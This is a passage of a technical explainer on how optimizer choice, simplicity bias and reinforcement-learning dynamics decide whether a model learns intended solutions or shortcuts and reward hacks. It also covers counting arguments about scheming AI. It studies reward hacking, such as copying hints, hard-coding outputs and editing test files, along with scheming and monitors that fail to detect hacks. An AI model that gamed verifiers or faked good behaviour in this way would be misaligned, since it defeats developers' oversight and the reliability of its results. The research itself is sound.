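and the best weights depend on how we measure their size $\|w\|$. For gradient descent the measure is ordinary length. *Sign descent* looks only at whether each slope is positive or negative and moves every weight by the same amount, and its measure is the size of the largest single weight (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each slope by a running estimate of its recent size, which has a similar levelling effect. Soudry and colleagues saw Adam settle on a different classifier from gradient descent in a small experiment, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) contains a proof that it converges to the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin.

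### Four features and a shortcut

The solution that gradient training favours can determine whether a classifier learns what its designers wanted. For example, suppose every training input is its label times $(1,1,1,2)$. The first three features are the intended signal, and the fourth is a shortcut that happens to match the label throughout training.

All weights start at zero, and the gradient is always a multiple of $(1,1,1,2)$, so gradient descent ends with weights in that direction. At each step, sign descent adds the same amount to every weight, so it ends along $(1,1,1,1)$. Both classifiers get every training input right. If we divide the first set of weights by 7 and the second by 5, the two classifiers give identical totals on every training input, so their losses are equal.

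Now let the shortcut reverse, so that an input with label +1 becomes $(1,1,1,-2)$. The totals are

$$\text{gradient descent: } 3-4=-1,\qquad \text{sign descent: } 3-2=+1.$$

The optimizer alone determined which signal the classifier used, since the data, the loss and the starting weights were the same. Gradient descent produced a classifier that follows the shortcut and gets every reversed input wrong, while sign descent produced one that follows the intended signal and gets them all right.

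Sign descent is not safer in general. If the shortcut has strength $s$ instead of 2, the total is $3-s^2$ for gradient descent and $3-s$ for sign descent. Gradient descent goes wrong once $s$ passes about 1.73 and sign descent once it passes 3, so the choice of optimizer matters only between those values. Sign descent does worse if the strong feature, again with strength 2, is the intended signal and the three weak ones are the shortcut. When that shortcut reverses, the total is $4-3=+1$ for gradient descent and $2-3=-1$ for sign descent. Gradient descent favours strong features and sign descent favours numerous ones, whether or not those features are the intended ones.

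Batch size can also affect which solution an optimizer favours. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) describes datasets on which Adam, when it sees one example at a time, converges to the same margin as gradient descent. The four-feature data is not one of these datasets, because all its examples push the weights the same way. Signum, another sign-based optimizer, converges to the $\ell_\infty$ margin at any batch size.

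The theory is also much weaker for neural networks. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) extends the margin results to problems with many classes, but only for linear models. According to *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026), training an important class of networks generally reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may not have the largest margin. We also can't predict which optimizer will do better on new data just from knowing which margin each one maximizes.

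### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can learn bent boundaries between classes, but they often learn straight ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure this tendency. They define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A feature needs one piece if positive values mean one class and negative values the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

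In one dataset each input had 50 features, one simple and 49 with five bands, and any of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test inputs, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, and shuffling all 49 others made no difference. The same happened with 249 banded features and one simple one. The networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

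Experiments with images gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros above cars and ones above trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it predicted only 95 per cent of labels, and combined it with seven-band features that could predict all of them. The networks still used the simple feature and got about 95 per cent of new inputs right. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

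These networks did not maximize the margin, although the linear theory might suggest they would. A boundary that used all the features would have been further from the data. Shah and colleagues also proved that, for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset, gradient descent puts nearly all the weight on the simple feature even when the banded one gives a much larger margin.

The evidence comes mostly from artificial data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. In natural images it is hard to identify the alternative features, let alone say which is simplest.

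Still, simplicity bias is a plausible cause of *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a cue that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. The surgical ink in the skin-cancer images and the shared words in McCoy's sentence pairs were shortcuts. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes another case, in which Jo and Bengio found that image networks depended heavily on surface statistics. Passing the training images through a Fourier filter badly damaged test performance.

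A bias towards simplicity encourages gaming when the gaming policy is simpler than the intended one. If a program is checked by three tests, copying the expected outputs may be simpler than writing an algorithm, but copying ten thousand outputs is not. A developer who adds tests might therefore change which way of passing is simplest, as well as the reward for cheating.

### Random networks that fit

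Shah and colleagues found simplicity bias with several optimizers and architectures, so the bias may not come from the optimizer. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same answers. If simple patterns of answers correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, even weights chosen at random would usually produce a simple pattern. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed this explanation.

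*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with random ones that happened to fit the same training data. The task was to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. The researchers trained a million networks on 10,000 images with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples for each step. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images. Those images can be labelled in $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways, and a network of this size could produce any of these labellings and still fit the training data perfectly. The researchers counted how often each function appeared after training. They then estimated how often it would appear among networks with random weights that fit the training data, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

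The two distributions were very similar. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability in both. The average error was 1.9 per cent for SGD and 1.6 per cent for random weights. Adam and other optimizers gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network's architecture is the main source of the bias and that the optimizer has only second-order effects.

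Second-order effects could still matter a great deal for gaming. For the common functions, the probabilities under SGD and random sampling typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close on a scale that spans 30 orders of magnitude. But an optimizer that raised the probability of a gaming policy from 20 to 60 per cent would change it by only a factor of three, which would hardly show on Mingard's plots.

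In 2022, Chiang and colleagues compared gradient descent with random sampling more directly. They were testing their *volume hypothesis*, which *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes as the idea that good solutions occupy larger regions of the space of possible weights. They drew random weights until a network fitted the training data. On very simple tasks, this "guess and check" method did about as well on new data as gradient descent.

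Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of that result to poor starting weights. They trained small image networks on 16 pictures of zeros and sevens. With Chiang's starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent on new pictures and guessing averaged 82.8. Those weights were so large that SGD had almost stopped moving by the time it fitted the data. With standard starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3 per cent and guessing did no better than before. Wider networks improved SGD but not guessing, and deeper networks made both worse. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer and the harm from depth to the architecture.

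The amount of training data explains part of the remaining disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They wanted to estimate how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. Guessing weights at random would take far too long with hundreds of training images, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and favours rarely visited levels of accuracy. With 30 training images of digits, the typical network that fitted them perfectly got 28.5 per cent of test images right, against 58.7 per cent for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The gap generally narrowed as the data grew, though with 600 images it was still 5 to 14 points.

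More data narrows the gap because each new image rules out some of the networks that fitted before. It would not help if the new examples all contained the same shortcut. In the four-feature example, suppose we draw weights at random, with every direction equally likely, and keep those that fit. The share that still gives the right answer when the shortcut reverses is

$$1-\frac{\arccos(-1/7)}{\pi}\approx 0.45,$$

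where $-1/7$ is the cosine of the angle between $(1,1,1,2)$ and $(1,1,1,-2)$. Guessing therefore follows the intended signal 45 per cent of the time, gradient descent never does and sign descent always does. A million more training inputs of the same form would change none of these figures.

The strongest theoretical result for the volume hypothesis has the same limit. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies a learning rule that picks uniformly at random from all the weights that fit the data. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, and the rule picks weights for a larger network of width $W$ and depth $D$ using $n$ examples. The paper proves that, with high probability, the larger network's error is at most about $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound grows in proportion to $W$, whereas the number of weights grows with $W^2$. The proof shows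 that the large network can reproduce the small one with a great many weight settings, and that these together take up more volume than the settings that fit the data but generalize badly.

Error here means error on new inputs from the same source as the training data. A shortcut that always works in training also works on those inputs, so a network that follows it generalizes perfectly by this definition. The experiments by Mingard, Peleg and Pakman also used ordinary test images. They help to explain why networks do not learn rules that fail on such images, but not why a network learns one successful rule rather than another.

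### Changing the optimizer

Experiments in which a shortcut stops working are more relevant to the question about gaming. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer networks with SGD and Adam to tell zeros from ones and twos. In the training images, every zero had a red patch in one corner and the other digits had a green one. When the researchers switched the colours, the network trained with SGD got 66.6 per cent right and the one trained with Adam got 86 per cent.

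They also used Shah's pictures of digits above photographs, but the digit matched the label only 95 per cent of the time. On the hardest combination of digit and photograph, SGD scored 0.8 per cent and Adam 14.2 per cent. When the researchers retrained just the last layer on data in which the digit no longer helped predict the label, the scores rose to 71.0 and 84.7 per cent. The SGD network had evidently learned a good deal about the photographs, but its last layer had made little use of it.

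In another of Vasudeva's tests, on artificial data, the researchers compared the two optimizers at the lowest training loss that both reached. Adam still had the higher test accuracy, at 97.9 per cent against 89.6.

Not every optimizer that evens out its updates shares Adam's advantage in these tests. Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, splits each layer's update matrix into independent directions and gives them all equal strength. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns patterns one by one, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

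In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks with either SGD or Muon on images of digits, adding to each image a pixel whose position gave away the answer. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel pointed to the wrong digit. By the end of training, the SGD network relied more on the digit's shape and the Muon network more on the pixel. On images without the pixel, however, SGD did better if the training pixel had been faint, and Muon did better if it had been bright. Much as in the four-feature example, favouring strong features helps when the intended signal is strong and hurts when the shortcut is strong.

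A second experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues gives an especially clear example of two solutions that fit the training data equally well. A linear network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input codes into four fixed vectors at any of seven outputs. The same rule applied to all 49 pairings of input code and output, but training covered only 14. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly. The network trained with SGD also handled the pairings it had never seen, whereas the one trained with the simplified Muon had memorized the training pairings and failed on the rest.

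Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the architecture fixes which functions a network can represent, but the optimizer limits which of them training can reach. In one demonstration, networks with identical starting weights learned three scrambled versions of a set of digit images, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or a variant of Adam. The Shampoo-trained networks' internal activity also occupied fewer dimensions.

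Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that the division between optimizer and architecture is partly arbitrary. For example, replacing each weight with a power of another number makes networks sparse, with most weights near zero. Changing the optimizer so that small weights move more slowly has an equivalent effect. The distinction matters most to a developer who is fine-tuning a large pretrained model and can change the optimizer but not the architecture.

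The volume hypothesis can explain why training avoids nearly all of Mingard's $10^{30}$ functions, but the optimizer can still determine which of the remaining few the network learns. Shortcuts are likely to be among those few because they tend to be simple. These experiments show that an optimizer can favour one solution over others that fit equally well, but none involved a reward or a verifier, so they don't show how often the favoured solution is one that games.

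### Why counting solutions is not enough

Another approach is to predict the result of training by counting the solutions that fit. Joe Carlsmith examined an argument of this kind in a 2023 report on *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. According to the argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would serve a wide variety of goals, whereas a non-schemer must have one of a much narrower range of motives. The conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer, because more schemers than non-schemers fit the training data.

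The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of a counting argument. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. One could argue in the same way that training will produce gaming, because there are countless ways to pass a set of tests without solving the task.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would lead us to expect extreme overfitting, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. Yet networks routinely do well on new data. In Mingard's experiment, more than half of the $10^{30}$ functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, and only about one in $10^{25}$ gets three or fewer wrong. A plain count would therefore predict an error of about 50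 per cent, but the trained networks averaged under 2 per cent.

One reply is that overfitting was once a serious problem, and that networks avoid it now because engineers found ways to prevent it. Nobody has a comparable set of techniques for scheming. Peleg and Hein's results only partly support this account of overfitting. They left out common aids to generalization, such as weight decay and altered copies of the training images, and SGD still reached 96.3 per cent. But it fell to 83.6 per cent with badly chosen starting weights, so good generalization still depends partly on settings that engineers learned from experience.

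Another reply drops the assumption that all solutions are equally likely. On this version, there are so many kinds of schemers that we should take them seriously until someone gives a good reason to think that training avoids them. This is more reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on how likely training is to reach each kind, which can't be determined by counting them.

Let $p(f)$ be the probability that training ends at solution $f$. Suppose $N_G$ gaming solutions and $N_I$ intended ones fit the data, with average probabilities $\bar p_G$ and $\bar p_I$. The odds of gaming are then

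$$\frac{\sum_{f\in G}p(f)}{\sum_{f\in I}p(f)}=\frac{N_G}{N_I}\times\frac{\bar p_G}{\bar p_I}.$$

A counting argument compares the number of gaming solutions with the number of intended ones and assumes that training is about equally likely to find each solution. If there are a million gaming solutions and one intended solution, this assumption makes the odds a million to one in favour of gaming. If the intended solution is instead a million times as probable as each gaming solution, the odds are one to one.

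Simplicity bias could easily produce a ratio that large. Suppose every extra bit in a solution's shortest description halves its probability. Twenty extra bits then make it about a million times less likely. Specifying one item in a list of a million also takes about twenty bits. So if a million gaming solutions differ only in such arbitrary details, their number adds almost nothing to the odds of gaming, because each one is about a million times less likely.

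The result also depends on what we count. In the four-feature example, exactly two patterns of answers fit the training data, one following the intended signal and one following the shortcut. If we count patterns, the intended signal has a 50 per cent chance, and if we count weights, it has a 45 per cent chance. Its actual chance is zero with gradient descent and 100 per cent with sign descent.

The same formula shows why the objection from overfitting does not prove that gaming is unlikely. The ratio $\bar p_G/\bar p_I$ can be tiny when the alternative to the intended solution is a jumble of errors, but a hack may be as simple as the intended solution, or simpler. The networks in these experiments also started from random weights, while a language model starts reinforcement learning with tendencies from its earlier training. For a coding model, the probability of ending up with a particular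 hack depends heavily on how often the model already writes it and on how each update changes that frequency.

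## Equations for reinforcement learning when honest and gaming answers earn the same

In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on its own answers. It writes several answers to a prompt, a verifier rewards some of them, and the update makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Policy-gradient* methods scale the update by how far each answer's reward exceeds a *baseline*, usually the average reward. GRPO, a variant widely used for language models, takes the average over a group of answers to the same prompt. Frequent answers appear in more of these groups, so they get more reinforcement. When an honest answer and a hack earn the same reward, this difference in frequency can determine which one the model learns to favor.

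### Why the commoner success pulls ahead

Suppose a model chooses from a fixed list of answers to one prompt. Each answer $i$ has an adjustable score $\theta_i$, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k}},\qquad J=\sum_k \pi_k r_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for answer $k$, and $J$ is the average reward, which training tries to raise. Increasing $\theta_i$ makes answer $i$ more likely and every other answer less likely. In symbols, the slope of $\pi_k$ is $\pi_k(\mathbb 1[k=i]-\pi_i)$, so

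$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=\sum_k r_k\,\pi_k(\mathbb 1[k=i]-\pi_i)=\pi_i\,(r_i-J).$$

Each answer's score therefore rises by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average.

For example, let a model solve a task honestly with probability 0.10, hack it with probability 0.05 and fail with probability 0.85. Both kinds of success earn 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.15. The updates, before multiplying by the step size, are

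$$\text{honest: } 0.10\times0.85=0.085,\qquad \text{hack: } 0.05\times0.85=0.0425,\qquad \text{failure: } 0.85\times(-0.15)=-0.1275.$$

The honest and gaming answers both earn 0.85 more than the average, but the honest answer's score rises twice as fast because the model writes it twice as often. The honest answer then becomes more common, so the next update favours it even more.

In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published a short proof that such a lead never stops growing. The proof assumes *gradient flow*, an idealized form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Take two answers that both earn the highest reward $r^*$, and let $\Delta=\theta_1-\theta_2$, which is the logarithm of $\pi_1/\pi_2$. Then

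$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(r^*-J).$$

The second factor is positive because softmax never gives a worse answer a probability of exactly zero. The first factor is positive whenever $\Delta$ is. If answer 1 starts ahead, $\Delta$ rises as long as it is positive, so it never falls to zero and the ratio keeps growing. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first proved this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They also proved that the probability of every answer with less than the highest reward approaches zero.

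Two quantities stay constant during training, and together they determine how far the lead grows and the hacked share at any later point. The scores of two equally rewarded answers change in the ratio $\pi_1/\pi_2=e^{\theta_1-\theta_2}$, so $e^{-\theta_1}-e^{-\theta_2}$ is constant. The sum of all the scores is also constant. The table shows the hacked share when failures have fallen to 1 per cent, treating failure as a single answer.

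| Starting probabilities | First updates | Hacked share at the start | Hacked share when failures reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 0.10, hack 0.05 | 0.085 and 0.0425 | 33% | 4% |
| Honest 0.05, hack 0.10 | 0.0425 and 0.085 | 67% | 96% |
| Ten honest answers of 0.01 each, hack 0.05 | 0.0085 each and 0.0425 | 33% | 85% |

In the last row, the model is honest as often as in the first, but it has ten different honest answers. The probability of the single hack grows proportionally faster than that of any honest answer, so it also gains on their combined probability. This could matter for code, where a task may have many correct programs but one obvious way to cheat.

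The ten honest answers lose only because each has a separate score. If they shared one score, they would become more likely together, and the result would match the first row. In a neural network, answers share weights to varying degrees, so rewarding one correct program usually makes similar programs more likely. So counting the honest answers is no more reliable here than counting solutions was for supervised learning.

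### When honest attempts earn less

A starting lead is less secure if the hack pays better. In Geodesic's example, the model can solve only 80 per cent of tasks, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, while the hack always earns 1. With the same starting probabilities as before, the average reward is 0.13, and the updates are

$$\text{honest: } 0.10\times(0.8-0.13)=0.067,\qquad \text{hack: } 0.05\times(1-0.13)=0.0435.$$

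The honest answer still grows faster at first, but its advantage shrinks as the average reward approaches 0.8, while the hack remains at least 0.2 better than an honest attempt. Under these equations, the honest answer's lead widens from two to one to slightly more than three to one, then starts to shrink once the average reward passes about 0.7. The hack eventually takes over, so an engineer would get a mostly honest model by stopping at a reward of 0.7 but not by training for much longer.

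So under exact gradients, the starting probabilities determine the final policy when honest and gaming answers earn the same reward, but only delay hacking when it earns more. The delay can still matter, because a real training run may end before the policy converges to hacking.

### How small batches leave the winner to chance

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers. The update then depends on how often each answer actually appeared, rather than on its probability. Suppose the first batch contains eight answers from the model that is honest 10 per cent of the time and hacks 5 per cent of the time. The chance that it contains at least one hack and no honest success is

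$$0.90^8-0.85^8\approx0.16.$$

In about one run in six, the first update therefore reinforces only the hack, even though the honest answer is twice as likely. With 64 answers in the batch, this happens in about one run in a thousand.

Geodesic simulated this process many times from a starting point at which two equally rewarded answers had the same probability. With small batches and large steps, runs ended with very different mixtures of the two answers, and many used one almost exclusively. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation. When the hack earned more reward, small batches also caused some runs to learn it from starting points that would have stayed honest for the same number of steps under exact gradients. Larger batches therefore make a run less likely to learn the hack by chance, but if hacks start out more common than honest answers, larger batches only make it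 more predictable that the run will learn to hack.

The same equations also apply when the alternatives are motives or styles that the reward ignores. Geodesic gave a simulated model two motives that produced identical behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two had indistinguishable training curves but generalized differently.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language-model version by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on the transcripts of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model wrote as each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A made it write almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40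 per cent to zero. The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can select among behaviours a model already has. It does not test what happens when two behaviours earn the same reward, because Alice earned more than Bob in this training.

### Hack bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues extended the theory to models whose answers share weights. They divide answers into correct ones ($G$), hacks ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). Let $p$ be the probability of acceptance and $q$ the hacked share. For each group $S$, let $g_S$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, in other words the direction in which to move the weights to make the group more likely. The difference $d=g_H-g_G$ is then the direction that favours hacks over correct answers. Under gradient flow, the log odds $z=\log(p_H/p_G)$ change at the rate

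$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p)\,(L+B),\qquad L=d\cdot(g_G-g_N),\qquad B=q\,\|d\|^2.$$

Moya and colleagues call $B$ hack bias and $L$ correctness-to-hack leakage. *Hack bias* is the rich-get-richer effect. Hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the rewarded answers, so hack bias is never negative and grows with $q$. *Leakage* can be positive or negative, and is positive if the change that turns rejected answers into correct ones also tends to turn correct answers into hacks.

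In the three-answer softmax model, leakage is always $-1$ and hack bias is $2q$. The hacked share therefore grows only if it exceeds one half, so the more common type of successful answer gains share. With shared weights, the threshold can differ from one half.

Moya and colleagues demonstrated this with a *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the policy makes a single choice for each prompt. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct answers, 16 hacks and 16 rejected answers. The policy scored answers by four numerical features, using the same weights for every prompt. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of the policy's answers. The researchers varied only how many of those accepted answers were hacks.

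| Starting hacked share | Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | Sum | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose throughout |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fell throughout |

The threshold here is 0.25 instead of 0.5, so hacks that started as 30 per cent of rewarded answers still increased their share. Correct answers became more frequent at first in that case because overall acceptance was rising quickly, then declined once the shift towards hacks outweighed that gain. A small neural network that learned its own features produced the same three patterns.

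The rejected answers also affected the outcome. On one feature, correct answers averaged −1 and hacks averaged +1. When rejected answers averaged −1.5, moving away from them meant moving towards the hacks, and correctness soon began to fall. When they averaged +0.5, moving away from them favoured correct answers, and correctness rose throughout the run. The starting hacked share was 0.3 in both cases, and the verifier rewarded correct answers and hacks equally. The kinds of failure a verifier rejects can therefore affect whether training favours the hacks it accepts.

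### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues proved that the record of a run's rewards, answers and gradients is not enough to identify hacks. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with all accepted answers correct in one and some of them hacks in the other. Training never uses information about whether answers are truly correct, so with the same random choices it produces the same record in both worlds. A monitor that relies only on this record must give the same result in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

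Knowing that hacks exist does not solve the problem, because the labels "correct" and "hack" can be swapped without changing the record. Any correction that makes hacks rarer under one labeling therefore makes correct answers rarer under the other. Moya and colleagues illustrated this with gradient regularization, which penalizes steep slopes in the reward. At one strength, it reduced hacks for part of the run under one labeling but never under the swapped one.

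This result means that no optimizer, however good, can break every tie in favour of the correct answers using the verifier's rewards alone. The proof does not cover a monitor with other information about the task, such as a reader who can recognize hard-coding.

### A language model that learned to copy

Moya and colleagues then tested their predictions on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each one with two digits, so the correct answer had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also included a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying it was a hack.

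Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30 per cent were correct, 30 per cent copied the hint and 40 per cent had a wrong last pair. On test prompts, the resulting model was correct 30.5 per cent of the time and hacked 39.1 per cent of the time. Hacks therefore made up 56 per cent of the two combined (the hacked share), compared with 50 per cent in the examples. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct, and the hacked share had reached 98 per cent. The hacked share rose in all five seeds and in runs from a second mixture of examples.

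The reward cannot have broken this tie, because it rewarded correct answers and hacks equally. The hacks' head start is an obvious possible cause, but the softmax equations leave the size of its effect uncertain. If all the failures count as one answer, a hacked share of 56 per cent should rise to only about 72 per cent by the time acceptance reaches 99.4 per cent. If the failures are scattered over a great many answers, it should rise to 97 per cent. Each failing answer's score then barely falls, so the successful answers' scores must rise much further before failures become rare, which gives the hacks' lead more time to grow.

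Other features of the experiment may have helped the hacks. Copying is the same operation on every prompt, whereas the correct answer depends on the rule and the digits. Each update also used only 16 answers. Comparing the two mixtures of examples doesn't separate these explanations because, as Moya and colleagues point out, changing the mixture alters the gradients as well as the starting shares. Hacks also began in the majority with both mixtures. A run in which they began as a clear minority would better test whether the head start was decisive.

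The same researchers reversed the outcome with *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. At each update they estimated which change to the weights would make the audited hacks more likely, and moved the weights the other way. Their preferred version first removes any part of this correction that would alter the acceptance rate, so that correct answers gain whatever probability the hacks lose. It reached 97.2 per cent correct, starting from the same fine-tuned model and sampling the same number of answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, gave 95.2 per cent.

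The simpler correction, without that adjustment, did just as well by the end, at 98.4 per cent with full auditing, so the improvement came mainly from the labels. The audits removed the tie by penalizing hacks, so they count as a change to the objective in the two-way test. With this penalty, a model that began with more hacks than correct answers ended up almost entirely correct.

### Staying close to the starting model

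Another line of research suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model as little as the reward allows. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that among the many policies that solve a new task, it tends to find one close to the starting policy. They measure distance by the *KL divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_i\pi_i\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{0,i}},$$

which is zero if the new policy $\pi$ equals the starting policy $\pi_0$ and grows as the two diverge.

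The closest policy that always earns the reward discards the failures and keeps the successes in their original proportions. For the model with probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, that policy gives two thirds honest answers and one third hacks, at a divergence of 1.90. An entirely honest policy has a divergence of 2.30 and an entirely hacking one 3.00. If training found the closest policy, hacks would stay at 33 per cent of successes.

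Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to the closest policy under strong assumptions. Each update must fit the filtered distribution exactly, or with errors whose sum is finite, and the policies must belong to a mathematical class that generally excludes neural networks. Ordinary gradient ascent violates the assumption about errors even for a softmax over three answers. The growing-ratio proof shows that it moves towards the entirely honest policy instead of stopping at the closest one.

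Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, identify when the starting proportions do survive. Developers often subtract a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reward. The best policy under this penalized objective is

$$\pi^*_i\propto\pi_{0,i}\,e^{r_i/\beta}.$$

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, answers with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so the odds between them stay the same for any $\beta$. If the hack earns more than honest attempts, the penalty limits the shift towards the hack but does not prevent it. For example, if honest attempts earn 0.8 and the hack earns 1, the odds in favour of the hack are multiplied by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ that factor is about 7.4, which turns odds of two to one against the hack into nearly four to one in its favour.

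The experiments in *RL's Razor* support a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Both methods could reach similar scores on the new tasks, but the models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, lost much less of their earlier ability, even without a KL penalty. In a smaller experiment, a network had to classify images of digits as odd or even by answering with any digit of the right parity, so many solutions scored equally well. The network's KL divergence from its starting point predicted almost exactly how much it forgot of another task.

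The cause appears to be *on-policy* training, in which the examples come from the current model. On the science questions, two on-policy methods changed the model less than two methods that learned from outside examples, whether or not the methods penalized wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data rather than to a KL penalty.

Whether staying close to the starting model helps prevent gaming depends on how often that model already hacks. If it writes a certain hack once in a million answers, a run that samples 100,000 answers has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, unless training makes the hack more common. On-policy training then protects the model from a loophole that outside examples might have taught it. If half of the model's successful answers are already hacks, the same training has plenty of hacks to reinforce,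 and a strong KL penalty would preserve them.

Li and colleagues observed this drawback of a KL penalty in a small arithmetic model. On one set of problems, training without the penalty cut the hacked share by about 10 percentage points and raised accuracy to 97.8 per cent. With a penalty of $\beta=0.3$, the hacked share stayed at its starting level and accuracy reached only 82.1 per cent. A KL penalty is therefore harmful when training would have removed hacks, although it is useful when training would otherwise amplify them.

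### Shared weights and practical optimizers

The softmax calculations treat each prompt separately, but in a neural network, updates for one prompt change the answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this with 64 multiplication problems and a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The transformer was small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others many problems shared one. The verifier made the same number of errors in both cases.

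The hacked share began at about 13 per cent. With plain gradient ascent, it fell to 5 per cent when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose to 100 per cent when all 64 shared one. This happened because training on a problem makes a wrong answer more likely on all problems if that problem accepts it, and less likely if it rejects it. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

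Li and colleagues derive an approximate threshold for when training favours a wrong answer whose updates reinforce one another across problems. The share of the answer's probability that falls on problems where it passes must exceed the model's current pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so a hack can become more likely at first and less likely later. By this reasoning, a trick that passes every test suite, such as editing the test file, is more dangerous than a hard-coded value that works on one task. Li and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for conflicting results in larger models, but they have not tested it there. Their model had about 100,000 parameters, and they taught it the wrong answers before reinforcement learning began.

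The growing-ratio theorem also depends on the optimizer. Sign descent, which moves every score by the same amount, would raise the honest answer and the hack equally in the softmax example. With exact gradients, their ratio would stay at two to one and the hacked share at 33 per cent, whereas ordinary gradient ascent reduces that share to 4 per cent. If hacks started in the majority, sign descent would be safer because it would not increase the ratio of hacks to honest answers.

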